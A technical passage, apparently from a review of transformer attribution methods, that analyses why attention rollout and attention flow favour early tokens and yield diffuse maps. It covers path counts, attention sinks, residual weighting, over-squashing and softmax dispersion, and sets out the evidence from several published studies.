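Multiplying this out gives 2^L terms, one for each way of choosing attention or the residual copy in every layer. Each term is a product of matrices whose rows sum to one, so each contributes the same share, 1/2^L, to every row of the rollout matrix. C(L, k) of these terms use attention in exactly k layers, so together they contribute C(L, k)/2^L of a row's weight, which is the probability of getting exactly k heads in L fair coin tosses.

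| Layers | No attention step | One step | Two steps | Three or more steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 9.4% | 23.4% | 65.6% |
| 12 | 0.02% | 0.29% | 1.6% | 98.1% |
| 28 | 0.0000004% | 0.00001% | 0.00014% | over 99.999% |

The one-step terms contain the answer position's direct attention to each token's state, with residual connections copying states unchanged in every other layer. In a model with 28 layers, these terms make up about one ten-millionth of the map's weight, while terms with 10 to 18 attention steps make up 91%. If the answer position gave all its attention in one layer to a single token, the one-step term for that layer would add only about 4 × 10⁻⁹ to the token's score. So if the model retrieves an answer in one such step, the rollout map will hardly show it unless longer paths happen to put weight on the same token. When Jin and colleagues traced the best path from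 the token that held the answer, the path moved between positions only once in 94% to 100% of prompts. They have not verified that the information takes this route.

Liang and colleagues base their order-level attention on the same expansion. They leave out the factor of one half, which changes the total but not the proportions between the groups, and they rescale each group so they can study it separately. They suspect that a model needs fewer useful attention steps than it has layers, and that the groups with many steps add nearly the same bias to every map.

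The text-recognition test supports this in part. For Qwen2-1.5B, accuracy rose from 52.6% with one-step maps to 67.1% with two-step maps and 76.5% with three-step maps, all far above full rollout. In a decoder with 28 layers, paths of one, two and three steps together make up only 0.0014% of the rollout map. For ELECTRA-base, an encoder, accuracy fell with each additional step, from 95.2% to 76.3% and then 58.1%, but the three-step maps still did far better than rollout, which scored 13.6%. The best number of steps evidently depends on the model.

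These shares depend heavily on the assumption that attention and the residual copy contribute equally. If attention supplied a fraction λ of each layer's output, as in Herasimchyk and colleagues' more general formula, the terms with k attention steps would carry C(L, k) · λ^k · (1 − λ)^(L − k) of the weight. With λ = 0.1 and 28 layers, the one-step terms would carry 16%. Direct attention therefore almost disappears from the sum in large part because rollout fixes λ at one-half.

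### Measured dependence on position

Jin and colleagues tested how closely the scores follow position in four decoders, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2. The prompts had at most 307 tokens. In some, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records, and in others it had to copy a word from a Wikipedia paragraph. They compared the scores of 12 tokens in each prompt. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked all 12 exactly from earliest to latest.

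For effective resistance, the correlation with closeness to the answer position ranged from −0.89 to −0.96 across the nine sets of prompts. The correlation for rollout was weaker and more variable, from −0.54 to −0.91. On Llama, attention flow followed position less strictly, with average correlations between −0.55 and −0.67. The last layer's limit alone would have produced a perfect order there too, so something else, such as narrow links out of the source token, must have restricted the flow from some tokens.

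Proposition 1 predicts a perfect order for both rollout and flow, however fast their scores grow. The measurements fit this well for flow on Qwen3 but only loosely for rollout. Flow depends only on the links that limit it, whereas rollout multiplies the link weights along each path. A weak link anywhere on a path therefore reduces that path's contribution to rollout, and the prompt's content can still change the ranking.

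Jin and colleagues also tested how much of the ranking comes from the layout. For the two 1.7-billion-parameter models, they computed effective resistance twice, first with the measured sensitivities as links and then with every link set to the same constant. The two rankings correlated at 0.99 for one model and 0.98 for the other, so a calculation that used neither the text nor the model's weights reproduced almost the entire ranking.

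The bias matters most when the important tokens come late. In one of the lookup tasks, the model had to follow a key to an intermediate word and then to a letter, and the relevant records were usually just before the question. On these 34 prompts, the average correlation with the effects of replacing tokens was −0.50 for attention flow and −0.03 for rollout. Scoring tokens only by their closeness to the answer position gave 0.50. In the simpler lookup task, where the relevant record could be anywhere, the correlations were 0.08 for flow and 0.23 for rollout. Thirty-four prompts is a small sample, but one would expect this drop from methods that favour early tokens.

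### Normalizing by the receptive field

Abnar and Zuidema proposed a correction that normalizes by the receptive field, the set of tokens that a position can attend to, but they gave no formula. They may have meant multiplying each position's attention weights by the number of tokens it can attend to, which would compensate for the smaller average weights at later positions. But if attention is uniform, this gives every attention link the same weight. Rollout and flow would still give early tokens higher scores because those tokens have more paths.

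Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, corrected the finished flow scores instead. They required that if every link has the same capacity c, every token's corrected score must also be c, a condition they call positional independence. To meet it, they divide the flow from the token at position m towards the prediction of token n by

1 + (O − (n − m)) − m,

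where O is the number of tokens in the decoder's sequence. In this formula, as printed, m cancels out and leaves 1 + O − n. The divisor is therefore the same for every source token and cannot change their relative scores. By Proposition 1, the flow with equal links is c(n − m), because position n − 1 makes the prediction for token n. Dividing by n − m would meet their condition.

Metzger and colleagues also describe the bias as favouring tokens that the model predicted later, the opposite of what Abnar and Zuidema expected and Jin and colleagues measured. But Metzger and colleagues' own experiments show a preference for early tokens. In GPT-2 and DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained on Reddit conversations, the first token contributed most to the flow regardless of the input. They suggest that DialoGPT may benefit from attending strongly to the first token because many Reddit comments are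 very short. The layout of the network offers a simpler explanation that covers both models. Position was not the only influence, however, since the flow shifted strongly towards "profession" when GPT-2 predicted "doctor" while continuing the sentence "My name is John, my profession is".

Dividing by n − m could still overcorrect. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, where flow equals the last layer's limit, all the scores lie between 0.5 and 1. Dividing them by d + 1 would always rank the last token first, and a token could never outrank one that is less than half as far from the answer position. The map would then favour late tokens instead of early ones.

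For rollout, dividing by the number of paths would be even worse. With 28 layers, a token 100 positions back could score at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁸, while the last token would score at least 4 × 10⁻⁹. Both corrections assume that all links are equal, and real attention is too uneven for them to work. A better baseline would be the average score that a token at the same distance receives across many unrelated prompts.

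## What happens to the sum as layers are added

The three-token decoder from the first section has two identical layers. Stacking more copies of that layer shows how depth alone changes a rollout map. In every layer, the last token still attends to token 2 twice as much as to token 1.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Effective number of tokens | Share of weight that differs between the maps for positions 2 and 3 |
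|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 2.65 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.3525 | 0.345 | 0.3025 | 2.99 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.298 | 0.166 | 2.70 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.680 | 0.229 | 0.092 | 2.27 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.941 | 0.051 | 0.008 | 1.28 | 0.04 |
| 28 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The map is flattest at two layers. As more layers are added, the weight concentrates on token 1, which has about 99.9997% of it by 28 layers. Summing over all paths can therefore produce either a diffuse map or a misplaced one, depending on the number of layers.

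Any attention weights lead to the limit (1, 0, 0), as long as the later positions keep giving the first one some minimum share of their attention. A map close to this limit therefore contains almost no information about the text. With four layers, one could still argue that token 1 deserves its lead, since much of what token 2 passes on came from token 1, but that argument doesn't justify the limit.

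### Why the rows grow alike

To add a layer, rollout multiplies the existing product R from the left by the new layer's matrix A. Row i of the result is

A(i, 1) · (row 1 of R) + A(i, 2) · (row 2 of R) + … + A(i, n) · (row n of R).

The weights in this sum add up to one, so each new row is an average of the old rows, and averaging brings rows closer together. If every position gives the same old row a weight of at least ε, any two new rows share that part of the average, so the largest difference between rows shrinks to at most 1 − ε of its previous size. In the example, every position gives position 1 a weight of at least 0.15, so each layer removes at least 15% of the largest difference.

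Each row is the map for one output position. As the rows become more similar, the map depends less on which position it is supposed to explain. The last column of the table shows this for positions 2 and 3.

The upper layers therefore also have little influence on a deep rollout map, because once the rows of R agree, averaging them with any weights gives the same row again. This could matter a great deal for retrieval. In the lookup tasks that Jin and colleagues gave to two Qwen3 models with 28 layers, the best path from the answer token usually moved to the answer position at layer 20. If the models read the answer there, and the rows are already similar by that layer, the rollout map will barely show which token they read.

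The limit of the rows depends on the mask. In an encoder with identical layers, the rows converge to the share of time that the random walk described in the first section would spend at each position in the long run. The residual connection slows convergence but does not change the limit. If all tokens receive the same total attention, the limit is a completely flat map. Adding layers can therefore leave an encoder with a diffuse map, whereas the decoder in the example had a flat map only temporarily as layers were added.

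### Collapse onto the first token

Under a causal mask, the random walk can only stay where it is or move towards the start of the prompt, and once it reaches the first position it stays there. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the walk therefore collapses onto the first position, even when the attention weights differ from layer to layer. Their Theorem 4.1 covers networks with one attention head per layer, no residual connections and no positional encodings (signals that tell a model each token's position). They assume that the learned matrices stay within fixed bounds, which keeps every permitted attention weight above some small positive number ε.

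As the number of layers t grows, the first token's share then approaches one for every output position. The share of any later token j is at most

C · (1 − (j − 1)ε)^t,

where C is a constant below one. A walk at position j or later can fall to any of the j − 1 positions before j, each with a probability of at least ε, and it cannot come back. The bound therefore shrinks fastest for the latest tokens.

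The theorem describes the limit as the number of layers grows, and it guarantees little at realistic depths. In a prompt of 256 tokens, ε can be at most 1/256, because the last position divides its attention among all 256 tokens. After 28 layers, the bound for the second token is still about 0.9 times C. Real maps may collapse much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show this.

Wu and colleagues extend the result to two other masks. A sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens, slows the collapse but doesn't prevent it. A prefix mask lets every position attend to all of the first K tokens. The weight then converges to those K tokens, and each keeps some share. An encoder is like a prefix that covers the whole input, so no token's share has to vanish.

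The proof depends on softmax never setting a permitted weight to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which replacing softmax with ReLU, a function that can output zero, reduced attention sinks. Their own experiments show that relative positional encodings, which make nearby tokens easier to attend to, only partly offset the preference for early tokens.

### How attention sinks speed up the collapse

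An attention sink can make the collapse happen within the depth of a real model, because rollout compounds the extra attention the sink receives at each layer.

Suppose the first token is the sink and receives a share s of every later position's attention in each layer. Half of each position's weight goes to the residual copy, so the weight that has not yet reached the sink shrinks by a factor of 1 − s/2 per layer. After 28 layers, a sink that receives 10% of the attention in each layer has 76% of the weight in the rollout map, and one that receives 30% has 99%.

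Sinks can also dominate an encoder's map, although in an encoder the walk can leave a sink. If the other positions each put a share s of their attention on the sink, and the sink puts a share u of its attention on them, the sink's share of the map approaches s/(s + u) as layers are added. With s = 0.3 and u = 0.1, that limit is 75%. This may be why Chefer and colleagues found most of rollout's weight on BERT's separator token.

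Liang and colleagues drew rollout maps of two texts for six models, three of them encoders (BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ELECTRA). The encoders' maps also concentrated on a few unimportant tokens and barely differed between the texts. This is a judgement by eye from two texts, but it shows the causal mask cannot be the whole explanation, because encoders don't have one.

To test how much grammar the maps contain, they also trained a separate network to predict which word each word of a sentence depends on, using only the map as input. From BERT's rollout maps, the network predicted the correct word 46.2% of the time, compared with 81.3% from maps built only from paths with a single attention step. For Qwen2-1.5B, the figures were 50.5% and 63.6%.

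Before training the network, and again in the text-recognition test, Liang and colleagues zeroed every value more than three standard deviations above its row's mean and rescaled the rest. This removed the most extreme sink weights, but rollout still did much worse than the single-step maps. Sinks hide differences between texts, but the remaining weight has evidently lost detail too, as one would expect after averaging the rows many times. Deleting the sink from a finished rollout map therefore fixes only part of the problem, at best.

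### Position dependence at each depth

Jin and colleagues ran a direct test of the effect of depth. They kept only the first k layers of the attention graph, scored the tokens, and correlated the scores with closeness to the answer position. These are the averages for the two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters:

| Score | First layers only | Full depth (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.59 with two layers | −0.66 |
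| Effective resistance | −0.50 with two layers, −0.79 with four | close to −1 |

With two layers, rollout tends to favour tokens near the answer, and with all 28 it favours tokens near the start. The three-token example reverses in the same way between one and two layers. Attention flow behaved almost exactly like effective resistance. Rollout probably changes more slowly because weak links reduce the contribution of many of its paths.

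The test shows that the preference for early tokens builds up with depth in trained models. It does not show whether their maps also pass through a flat stage, because Jin and colleagues measured only the order of the scores. Stopping rollout at the depth where the correlation crosses zero would not make sense, because the resulting map would describe an intermediate state of the model and ignore everything the later layers do.

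### Rank collapse and the residual connection

If rollout described the contents of the states correctly, all the states in a deep decoder would end up as nearly the same mixture, dominated by the first token. Networks made only of attention do lose the differences between positions. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in transformers without residual connections or feed-forward networks, the output converges to a matrix whose rows are all identical, under conditions on the size of the learned matrices and of the initial differences. This is called rank collapse because such a matrix has rank one.

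The states converge even faster than the theory of averaging with fixed weights predicts. As they become similar, the match scores become similar too, so different positions attend to the same tokens in nearly the same proportions, and the next layer mixes the states more thoroughly. Dong and colleagues estimate, as a rule of thumb, that ordinary averaging needs about a dozen layers to shrink the differences by a factor of 1,000, while attention needs two or three.

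Complete transformers do not collapse in this way. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the residual connection did the most to prevent the collapse. Feed-forward networks slow it down, and layer normalization does not help. The researchers suspect that the residual connection works by providing short paths, including one that skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged.

Rollout includes the residual connection but still collapses, because it halves the copied state in every layer. After 28 layers, the path that uses no attention has almost no weight left. In the model itself, the attention block adds its output to the state without shrinking the copy first. Later normalization rescales both parts together, so how much of the original state survives depends on the size of what attention adds. In BERT, enough survives for Brunner and colleagues to recognise most input words from the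 last layer.

### What a residual weight of one-half assumes

To estimate λ, the share that attention supplies in each layer, Herasimchyk and colleagues split the size of the new state between the old state and the attention output. If one adds the attention output first, it contributes its own size. If one adds it second, it contributes the difference between the sizes of the new and the old state. They average the two and divide by the size of the new state:

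λ = (|new state| + |attention output| − |old state|) / (2 · |new state|).

When the attention output is as large as the old state, λ is one-half, whatever their directions. Rollout uses this value in every layer, so it treats every attention update as being as large as the state. If the update is only a tenth as large as the state and at right angles to it, λ is about 0.05.

In a deep model, the smaller weight keeps the map from collapsing onto the first token. With λ = 0.05, 28 copies of the example's layer give the map (0.464, 0.260, 0.275) instead of (1, 0, 0). The first token still has the largest value, but the last token now slightly outranks the middle one, and the effective number of tokens is 2.89.

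Using a smaller λ only delays the collapse, however. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under assumptions much like those of Wu and colleagues, that the outcome depends on the sum of λ over all layers. Later tokens keep some of the weight if this sum stays finite as the model gets deeper, but the first token ends up with all of it if the sum grows without limit. Any fixed positive λ therefore leads to collapse eventually. Over 28 layers, the sum is 14 with the usual λ of one-half and 1.4 with λ = 0.05.

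Herasimchyk and colleagues describe three influences on the map at a given depth. The causal mask moves weight towards the start of the prompt, while the residual connection and positional encodings that favour nearby tokens keep it near the end. Together, these influences can produce a U-shaped profile, with more weight at both ends than in the middle. The theory does not require this shape, and Herasimchyk and colleagues construct a three-token case in which the middle token gets the most weight.

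### U-shaped profiles in real models

To see which residual weight fits real models, Herasimchyk and colleagues compared rollout with measured influence in ten decoders with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used three text collections and 256-token prompts. They measured influence as the size of the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input vector, averaged at each position over many prompts. The resulting profiles were broad and often U-shaped.

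They then computed how far weight would have to move, as a fraction of the prompt's length, to turn the rollout profile into the measured one. The last column gives the result when they measured influence by setting input vectors to zero instead, on one of the text collections:

| Residual weighting | Average distance to gradient influence | Average distance to blank-out influence |
|---|---|---|
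| No residual connection (λ = 1) | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Fixed at one-half | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Measured in each layer | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Fixing the weight at one-half was hardly better than leaving out the residual connection. Without the connection, rollout put most of its weight near the first token, so the distance of 0.62 means that the measured influence lay, on average, a little past the middle of the prompt. The two measures of influence differed by 0.06, so a better weighting could gain little more.

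The advantage is smaller for three of the ten models on 2,048-token prompts from Wikipedia, where their distances were 0.15 to 0.20 with the fixed weight and 0.14 to 0.16 with the measured one. In the other seven models, the distances were 0.45 to 0.74 with the fixed weight and 0.04 to 0.16 with the measured one. The three models all use a positional encoding that lowers the match score steadily with distance, so the walk needs many more steps to reach the start of a long prompt.

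The results also depend on how λ is measured. Herasimchyk and colleagues tried a simpler formula that divides the size of the attention output by the sum of that size and the size of the old state. On one text collection, this raised the average distance from 0.10 to 0.24, and the distance for the largest Qwen2.5 model from 0.12 to 0.48. But the simpler formula was better for three of the ten models, so there is no obvious replacement for one-half.

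A further experiment supports the idea that the balance between attention and the residual copy shapes the profile. Herasimchyk and colleagues predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would change if every attention output were multiplied by 0.8 or 1.2, then tested this in six models. They predicted the direction of the change correctly in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. Most changes were smaller than predicted, which the researchers attribute to effects on later layers that the prediction left out.

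In these measured profiles, the first tokens have more influence than the middle ones on average, but far less than a collapsed rollout map gives them. A U-shaped profile can also have a rank correlation with position near zero, because the two ends offset each other, so it is compatible with Jin and colleagues' finding that the effects of replacing tokens were almost unrelated to position.

All these results are averages over many prompts. For the five models with the distance-based encoding, Herasimchyk and colleagues also removed the text from the calculation, so that attention depended only on position. For Falcon-RW-7B, one of these models, the predicted profile was still within 0.02 to 0.05 of the measured one. A map can therefore closely match the average influence at each position without containing any information about which words mattered in a particular prompt. Herasimchyk and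 colleagues did not test whether the measured weights help rollout rank the tokens of a single prompt.

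## Over-squashing, over-mixing and softmax dispersion

Lan and colleagues look for the cause of diffuse maps in the model itself, rather than in rollout's path counts and repeated averaging, and name three properties of deep decoders. Over-squashing, as they describe it, weakens information as it travels across many layers or tokens, so rollout adds up many faint signals. Over-mixing makes the states at different positions more alike, which could blur the attention patterns. Softmax dispersion spreads attention more evenly as the number of tokens grows. They conclude that summing over all paths tends to accumulate noise from these weak or indistinct signals.

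The three ideas come from research on what transformers can compute. That research does not study attribution maps, so the argument that each property leads to diffuse maps is Lan and colleagues' own.

### Over-squashing

The term comes from work on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. If many points can reach a distant point only through a few links, the state at that point hardly responds to any one of them. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero and colleagues applied this idea to decoders. Written out, their limit on how strongly the final state y can respond to a small change in a token's input vector x is

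|∂y/∂x| ≤ C · (the sum, over all paths from the token, of the product of the path's link weights).

In this formula, a link's weight is its attention weight divided by β, a constant that stands for a normalization step. Links that stay at the same position have 1 added to this weight. The factor C covers the feed-forward networks and the other normalization steps, and is the same for every token.

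The limit equals the rollout score only in a special case, but the two give tokens the same relative scores much more generally. With β = 1, each link weighs twice as much as in rollout, so every token's limit is its rollout score multiplied by the same number. Other values of β correspond to rollout with a different residual weighting, in which attention supplies a fraction λ = 1/(1 + β) of each layer's output. For example, β = 19 gives λ = 0.05. If the theorem's assumptions hold, a rollout map with the matching λ shows the upper limits on the tokens' influence, rescaled to sum to one.

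This makes the theorem a poor basis for Lan and colleagues' argument. An upper limit on a token's influence can prove that the influence is small only if the limit is low. A token with a low limit compared with the others also gets a low rollout score, so the rollout map already shows any squashing that the theorem can prove.

Lan and colleagues also write that over-squashing leaves the influence of distant inputs "severely attenuated". Barbero and colleagues' account implies the opposite, because early tokens have the most paths. To illustrate this, they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 to copy a zero at either the start or the end of a row of ones. The model found the zero at the start more easily. With about 300 digits, it began to answer "one" when the zero was at the end. Rows of identical digits are unusual prompts, and the model did better when ones and zeros alternated. Barbero and colleagues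 suggest that models often retrieve information near the end of ordinary prompts well because training teaches them to attend to recent tokens.

### Representational collapse

Lan and colleagues treat over-mixing and representational collapse as one phenomenon, but the collapse theorem in *Transformers need glasses!* compares two prompts that are identical except that one repeats the last token once more. Barbero and colleagues prove that the final states for the two prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, provided the states stay bounded and positional information fades with distance. In a long prompt, one more token barely changes the softmax weights, so the last position computes almost the same average. The extra token has to be a repeat because the residual connection would otherwise carry the difference between the two last tokens into the final states.

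Barbero and colleagues observed this in Gemma 7B, a smaller Google model. When the prompt contained about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by little more than the rounding error of the number format. The states converged more slowly with random digits, and commas after every third digit kept them apart.

Collapse means the additional token has almost no effect on the output, so an accurate map should give it a score near zero. If the model's answer depends a little on each of 1,000 ones, an accurate map should be nearly flat. The theorem does not show that rollout overweights any of these tokens.

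### Over-mixing and attention sinks

Over-mixing is the excessive blending of states in very deep models or very long prompts. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures mixing by how strongly a position's final state responds to a change in another token's input vector. It extends the earlier limit, which is again a sum over paths, to layers with several attention heads.

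In their proof, a link's weight is the sum of the attention weights of all H heads, plus 1 if the link stays at the same position. Rescaling the weights gives a rollout with λ = H/(H + 1), which is 0.97 for the 32 heads per layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The limit gives very little weight to the residual connection because it must hold even when all heads push the state in the same direction. It would probably be a poor guide to actual influence, since Herasimchyk and colleagues found that even a λ of one-half fitted their ten models poorly.

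The 2025 paper mainly argues that attention sinks help trained models avoid over-mixing. The first token's value vector is unusually short, so when no other token has useful information for a head, the head can attend to the first token and add almost nothing to the position's own state. For example, one head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the marker at the start of the prompt. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. The first token attracts attention because of the direction of its key vector, even though that vector is short too.

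To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and traced the effect through Gemma 7B. When they removed the start marker, the change spread much more widely through the model's states and the attention patterns became smoother. The test covered only one word in one paragraph. Removing the marker may also disturb a model in other ways. In small models that they trained with a fixed start marker, removing it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. It is therefore unclear how much of the extra spreading in Gemma came from the missing attention sink and how much from the model no longer working properly.

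Their training experiments are more convincing. Models with about 120 million parameters developed almost no sinks when trained on 128-token texts but strong ones when trained on longer texts, even though each model saw the same total number of tokens. Sinks were also more common in larger models. The share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded 80% rose from 46% in Llama 3.1 8B to 78% in Llama 3.1 405B. Both results fit the view that mixing must be limited more strongly as prompts and networks grow.

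This weakens the case for over-mixing as a cause of diffuse maps. Lan and colleagues cite the 2025 paper for this problem, but according to that paper, trained models largely learn to control it. Rollout cannot account for this control because it treats attention to the first token as a transfer of that token's content. This exaggerates a weak signal, but it makes the map too concentrated on one token rather than diffuse.

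The effect should be strong in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Lan and colleagues tested. If 46% of its heads give the first token at least 80% of their attention, the average over heads is at least 37%. At that rate in each of its 32 layers, all other tokens together would keep less than 0.2% of the rollout weight. This estimate is rough because the 46% figure comes from 64-token texts, and *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that sinks weaken as texts get longer. Lan and colleagues scored only the passage tokens, not the start marker, so the sink's score could not lower rollout's result in their ranking test. If those maps were diffuse, the spread must have been in the small share of weight left to the other tokens.

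### Softmax dispersion

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that attention cannot stay focused on a few tokens as prompts grow without limit. Let δ be the difference between the highest and lowest match scores in one row of attention. Each of the n softmax weights lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. If δ stays below some fixed value as n grows, every weight shrinks towards zero.

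Their theorem shows that δ stays below a fixed value in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The input vectors come from a finite set, so they are bounded. Feed-forward layers are continuous functions, which map bounded regions to bounded regions, and attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the same bounds as the vectors being averaged. The match scores therefore have a maximum and a minimum that do not depend on prompt length.

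Suppose one item has a match score 5 points above all the others, which are equal. Its weight is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), where e⁵ is about 148:

| Items | Weight of the top item | Effective number of tokens | Gap needed for a weight of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 12 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 13% | about 600 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | about 9,400 | 9.6 |

The gap between the item's score and its competitors' scores is the same in each row, but the number of competitors grows. The gap needed to maintain a given weight grows with the logarithm of n. A lemma in *Sessa* (2026), a paper on an alternative attention design, shows that even when competitors have unequal scores, a gap of ln((n − 1)/ε) guarantees the top item a weight of at least 1 − ε. With 10,000 items, a gap of about 10.1 guarantees a weight of at least 60%.

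When Veličković and colleagues gave two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the difference between the highest and lowest match scores averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model. In a prompt of that length, a head with a difference of 5.7 cannot give any token more than about 7% of its attention. But the largest difference in the 2B model was 14.8, enough to give one token over 99%. Most heads may therefore spread their attention widely in a long prompt, while a few can still concentrate it on one token.

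Dispersion can also reduce a model's accuracy. Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report which of ten classes it belonged to. As the sets grew, the attention weights spread out and accuracy fell from 98.6% with 16 items to 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Sharpening the softmax without retraining raised accuracy at 1,024 items to 57.7%, which suggests that dispersion caused some of the errors. The network was averaging many items instead of selecting one, so a flat attribution map would have described it correctly.

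Dispersion in one layer does not necessarily spread to the next. In an encoder without residual connections, a completely dispersed layer would give every position the same state, so all later attention would be uniform. Veličković and colleagues point out that this does not hold with residual connections or a causal mask, because some differences between states survive and later layers can amplify them.

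The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit, and the experiment used sets far larger than those in training. Lan and colleagues tested rollout on passages averaging 169 tokens, with a maximum of 512, which is short for a current model. Among 169 tokens, an item with a 5-point lead still gets 47% of a head's attention. Dispersion is therefore a weak explanation for poor results on a paragraph, though it may matter a great deal in prompts of 100,000 tokens.

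### When the sum exaggerates weak signals

The three properties, if present, belong to the model, so a diffuse map may be accurate if the model's states mix many tokens or its heads spread their attention. Lan and colleagues' argument counts against rollout only if tokens with little influence get a larger share of the map than of the actual effect.

Dispersion can make an attribution map extremely diffuse while keeping its scores proportional to the items' contributions. In the example with 10,000 items, the top item has 148 times the weight of any other. If the items' transformed state vectors have equal length, the top item also contributes 148 times as much to the head's output as any other.

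The 9,999 other items together have 98.5% of the weight, but if their vectors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum is only about two-thirds as long as the top item's contribution. Adding up their scores would then greatly overestimate their joint effect. But cancellation makes a single token's score wrong only when it occurs between contributions from that same token along different paths, not between different tokens.

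Over-squashing comes closest to supplying the missing claim, but only because of a step in the proof. Both papers by Barbero and colleagues derive their limits by adding up the lengths of the vectors from different paths, which ignores any cancellation between them. Suppose token A has one path with a weight of 0.2, and token B has 100 paths with a weight of 0.002 each. Rollout scores both at 0.2. If B's 100 contributions point in random directions, their sum has a length of only about 0.02, so rollout overstates B tenfold compared with A.

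Whether trained models work like this needs to be tested empirically. Neither paper compares its limit with the actual response, so they do not show how much cancellation there is or whether it is greater for weak tokens. Over-mixing does not answer the question either, because it makes the states similar, and more similar contributions should cancel less.

Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels along a few strong routes, while many weak routes from early tokens add up to a position effect in rollout. In their replacement tests, the measured effects hardly depended on position, but rollout scores did. This is good evidence for part of the hypothesis, that the sum gave early tokens too much weight on those prompts. It does not show that cancellation was the reason, since attention sinks could produce the same bias. It also concerns only whether maps put weight on the wrong tokens,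 not whether they are diffuse.

### The evidence for the three causes

Lan and colleagues infer the causes from rollout's poor scores, which they call "consistent with" over-squashing and softmax dispersion. The scores are equally consistent with sinks, path counts or a wrong residual weight. None of their experiments varies over-squashing, over-mixing or dispersion while keeping the other two fixed. If dispersion were the main cause, rollout should do worse on longer passages even when the answer is equally easy to find. If over-mixing were the main cause, rollout should get worse as it includes more of the upper layers, where the states are most alike.

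Lan and colleagues offer some indirect evidence by comparing two variants of their method. The method multiplies the output position's attention weights for each input token across all layers. It includes a step meant to compensate for over-squashing in long answers by redistributing attention on already generated words to the input tokens. Removing this step made almost no difference, but Lan and colleagues suggest that the answers may have been too short for it to matter.

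The other variant averaged the attention weights over all heads, as rollout does, instead of taking the strongest head. It ranked the answer tokens almost as well as the full method and far better than rollout. It used the same model, with the same mixing and dispersion, so it should also have failed if either had erased the signal from the averaged weights. The weights evidently still contained information about the answer, so rollout's poor ranking more likely comes from how it combines them than from the weights themselves.

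## What attention weights leave out before anything is summed

A competing explanation attributes noisy, diffuse maps to the link weights rather than to the sum over all paths. In calculus, the exact sensitivity of an output to an input token is also a sum over all paths, so summing alone cannot make a map wrong.

### The chain rule as a sum over paths

Let y be the score of one output, such as a class or a possible next word. Chefer and colleagues write the chain rule for a number x_j in the states below a layer as

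∂y/∂x_j = the sum over all i of (∂y/∂x_i) · (∂x_i/∂x_j),

where the x_i are the numbers in the states above that layer. Expanding each ∂y/∂x_i through the next layer, and so on up to the output, turns the gradient into a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its local derivatives. Rollout has the same form, with attention weights in place of the derivatives.

The gradient sums over at least as many paths as rollout does, yet by definition it correctly measures how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Having many paths from early tokens can therefore distort a score only if the link weights mismeasure what those paths carry.

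Jin and colleagues, who argue against all-path methods, accept part of this. They write that if attention stayed fixed, influence would be linear and equal to a sum over routes, which they identify with rollout. This also requires rollout's assumption that layers only average the states.

### Contributions that cancel

Attention weights are never negative, so they leave out the sign that a local derivative can carry, and in rollout another path can only raise a token's score. Suppose token A reaches the output along two paths that contribute +0.5 and −0.5, and token B along one path that contributes +0.3. The signed total is 0 for A and 0.3 for B. If only the sizes of the contributions are summed, A scores 1 and B scores 0.3, so A gets 77% of the map despite having no net effect.

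GPT-2 small has opposing paths of this kind. Earlier research traced how it completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Some attention heads copy names from the prompt to the output, while others detect the second "Bob" and suppress that name. *Every Component Is a Lookup* proposes UNPACK, a method that sums signed credit over all paths. Of the positive credit UNPACK assigned for predicting the repeated name, 22.2% went to the name's first mention and only 7.3% to its second.

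The same experiment included Information Flow Routes, a method with unsigned scores. In control prompts where no name repeats, it gave a name 7.2% of the credit whether the output being explained was that name or another one. UNPACK gave the name 23.9% of the credit when it was the output and 8.7% when another name was.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) defends summing over paths. He argues that paths that share links need no special treatment when contributions have signs and combine linearly around the model's current state, because their contributions add up. He rejects attention flow for this purpose because its capacities cannot be negative, and because a bottleneck limits how much could pass along a path without showing how much arrives.

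Oskin's measurements also show how many more components an explanation can need when the signs of their contributions are lost. He trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and split each prediction into the contributions of 46,080 components (single feed-forward units and single channels of attention heads). It took a median of 53 components, added from the largest positive contribution down, to reach 90% of the net total, and 23,971 to reach 90% of the total of absolute values.

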